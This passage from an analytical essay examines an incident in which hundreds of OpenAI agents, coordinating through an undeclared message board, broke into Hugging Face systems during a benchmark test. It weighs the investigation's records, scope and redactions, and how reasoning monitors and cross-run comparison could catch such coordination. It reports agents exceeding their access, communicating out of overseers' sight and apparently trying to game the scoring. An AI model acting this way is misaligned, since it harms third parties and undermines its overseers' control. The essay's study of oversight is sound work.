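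The records agree well on timing. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, about 44% of the total, took place on 11 July. Traffic on the agents' board also peaked that day. The two counts come from different computers, so the same logging error is unlikely to have produced both peaks.

The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes their aim in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Either motive could explain a search through private data about the benchmark, so Hugging Face could hardly have identified the motive from actions alone. The agents' written reasoning favours Wijk and colleagues' explanation but does not prove it. Many of the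 agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

| Record | What it showed | What it would have missed on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | Requests, assignments and shared files, under claimed names | The agents' reasoning, most of their actions, and messages sent elsewhere |
| Transcripts | Each agent's actions and reasoning | Activity lost in resets, and much of what happened inside Hugging Face |
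| OpenAI's security alerts | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | The connection with Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | Actions against its systems | How hundreds of agents had divided the work |

The passages Schneier quotes refer to "the agent", in the singular. This is a reasonable description of the intruder from the target's perspective, but it hides the feature of the incident that matters most for traceability.

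Agreement between the published reports is weaker evidence than agreement between the logs behind them, because the reports are less independent of one another. OpenAI's report draws on the METR and Redwood investigation, which relied on both companies for some technical details of the attack.

### The terms of access

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the repository was replaced on 6 July. The scope excluded the earlier message boards in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

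These limits exclude most of what critics have since asked about. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The outside investigation can explain how the agents cooperated but not why OpenAI let the tests continue after the June alert, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's own account for that.

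OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited word-for-word excerpts of reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. Some redactions prevent readers from checking a result. For example, the investigators calculated that resets had removed 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, then lowered the estimate to 3–4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The report says at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is much better than redacting without saying so, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

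Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They defend the arrangement, describing OpenAI as very forthcoming and the investigation as a strong precedent. OpenAI did invite them back twice, and it supplied the data that showed how incomplete its first selection had been. That makes their account of the agents' cooperation more credible, but it can't make up for the questions they had agreed not to investigate.

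In an earlier post, METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation after such incidents. Three of its topics were not part of the agreement with OpenAI:

- whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would do something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it.

The first and third would require records from other runs and from training. The second requires a model that investigators can run, and they had no access to the main model in this incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and says its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from repeating a run without the message board to see whether the agent would still have attacked Hugging Face. A company could instead keep such a model in a sealed test environment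 until outside investigators have finished their work.

METR also sent OpenAI two detailed requests for the data it needed to check that the records were complete. After the first, on 3 August, OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because collecting more would take too long. It agreed to most of the second, ten days later. Future agreements could set out from the start a simple rule for selecting transcripts, which the outsiders would know, and provide for testing the selection with random messages.

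### A favourable case for investigators

The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale through an undeclared channel and that outsiders can reconstruct much of it afterwards, but not how often either happens. The investigators also had unusually good conditions. The agents exchanged text and often wrote openly about their plans, the board preserved messages that were missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied both the records and the computing power. The investigators would have had far less evidence if the agents had exchanged vectors or if the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days.

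The agents were also running without the usual safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions it uses in its products could make a model over a hundred times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym tests. These are the company's own figures, but they are a reason not to use this case to estimate the risk in ordinary products.

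### Monitoring since the incident

OpenAI plans to improve monitoring and alerts in its research systems, monitor agents' written reasoning, and centralise its incident response. The company has also searched the reasoning from millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI could discover this afterwards only because it had kept the reasoning.

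A program that monitored the agents' reasoning would have had plenty to find in July. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it came across the board. Such a program will find less in newer models that often write little or no reasoning.

A monitor that reads one run at a time can also flag a strange use of the repository without revealing that hundreds of other agents are doing the same. To detect coordination, it would have to compare runs. For example, it could keep hashes of short passages that each agent writes to a shared service and raise an alert when the same passages appear in the context of another agent that should be working alone.
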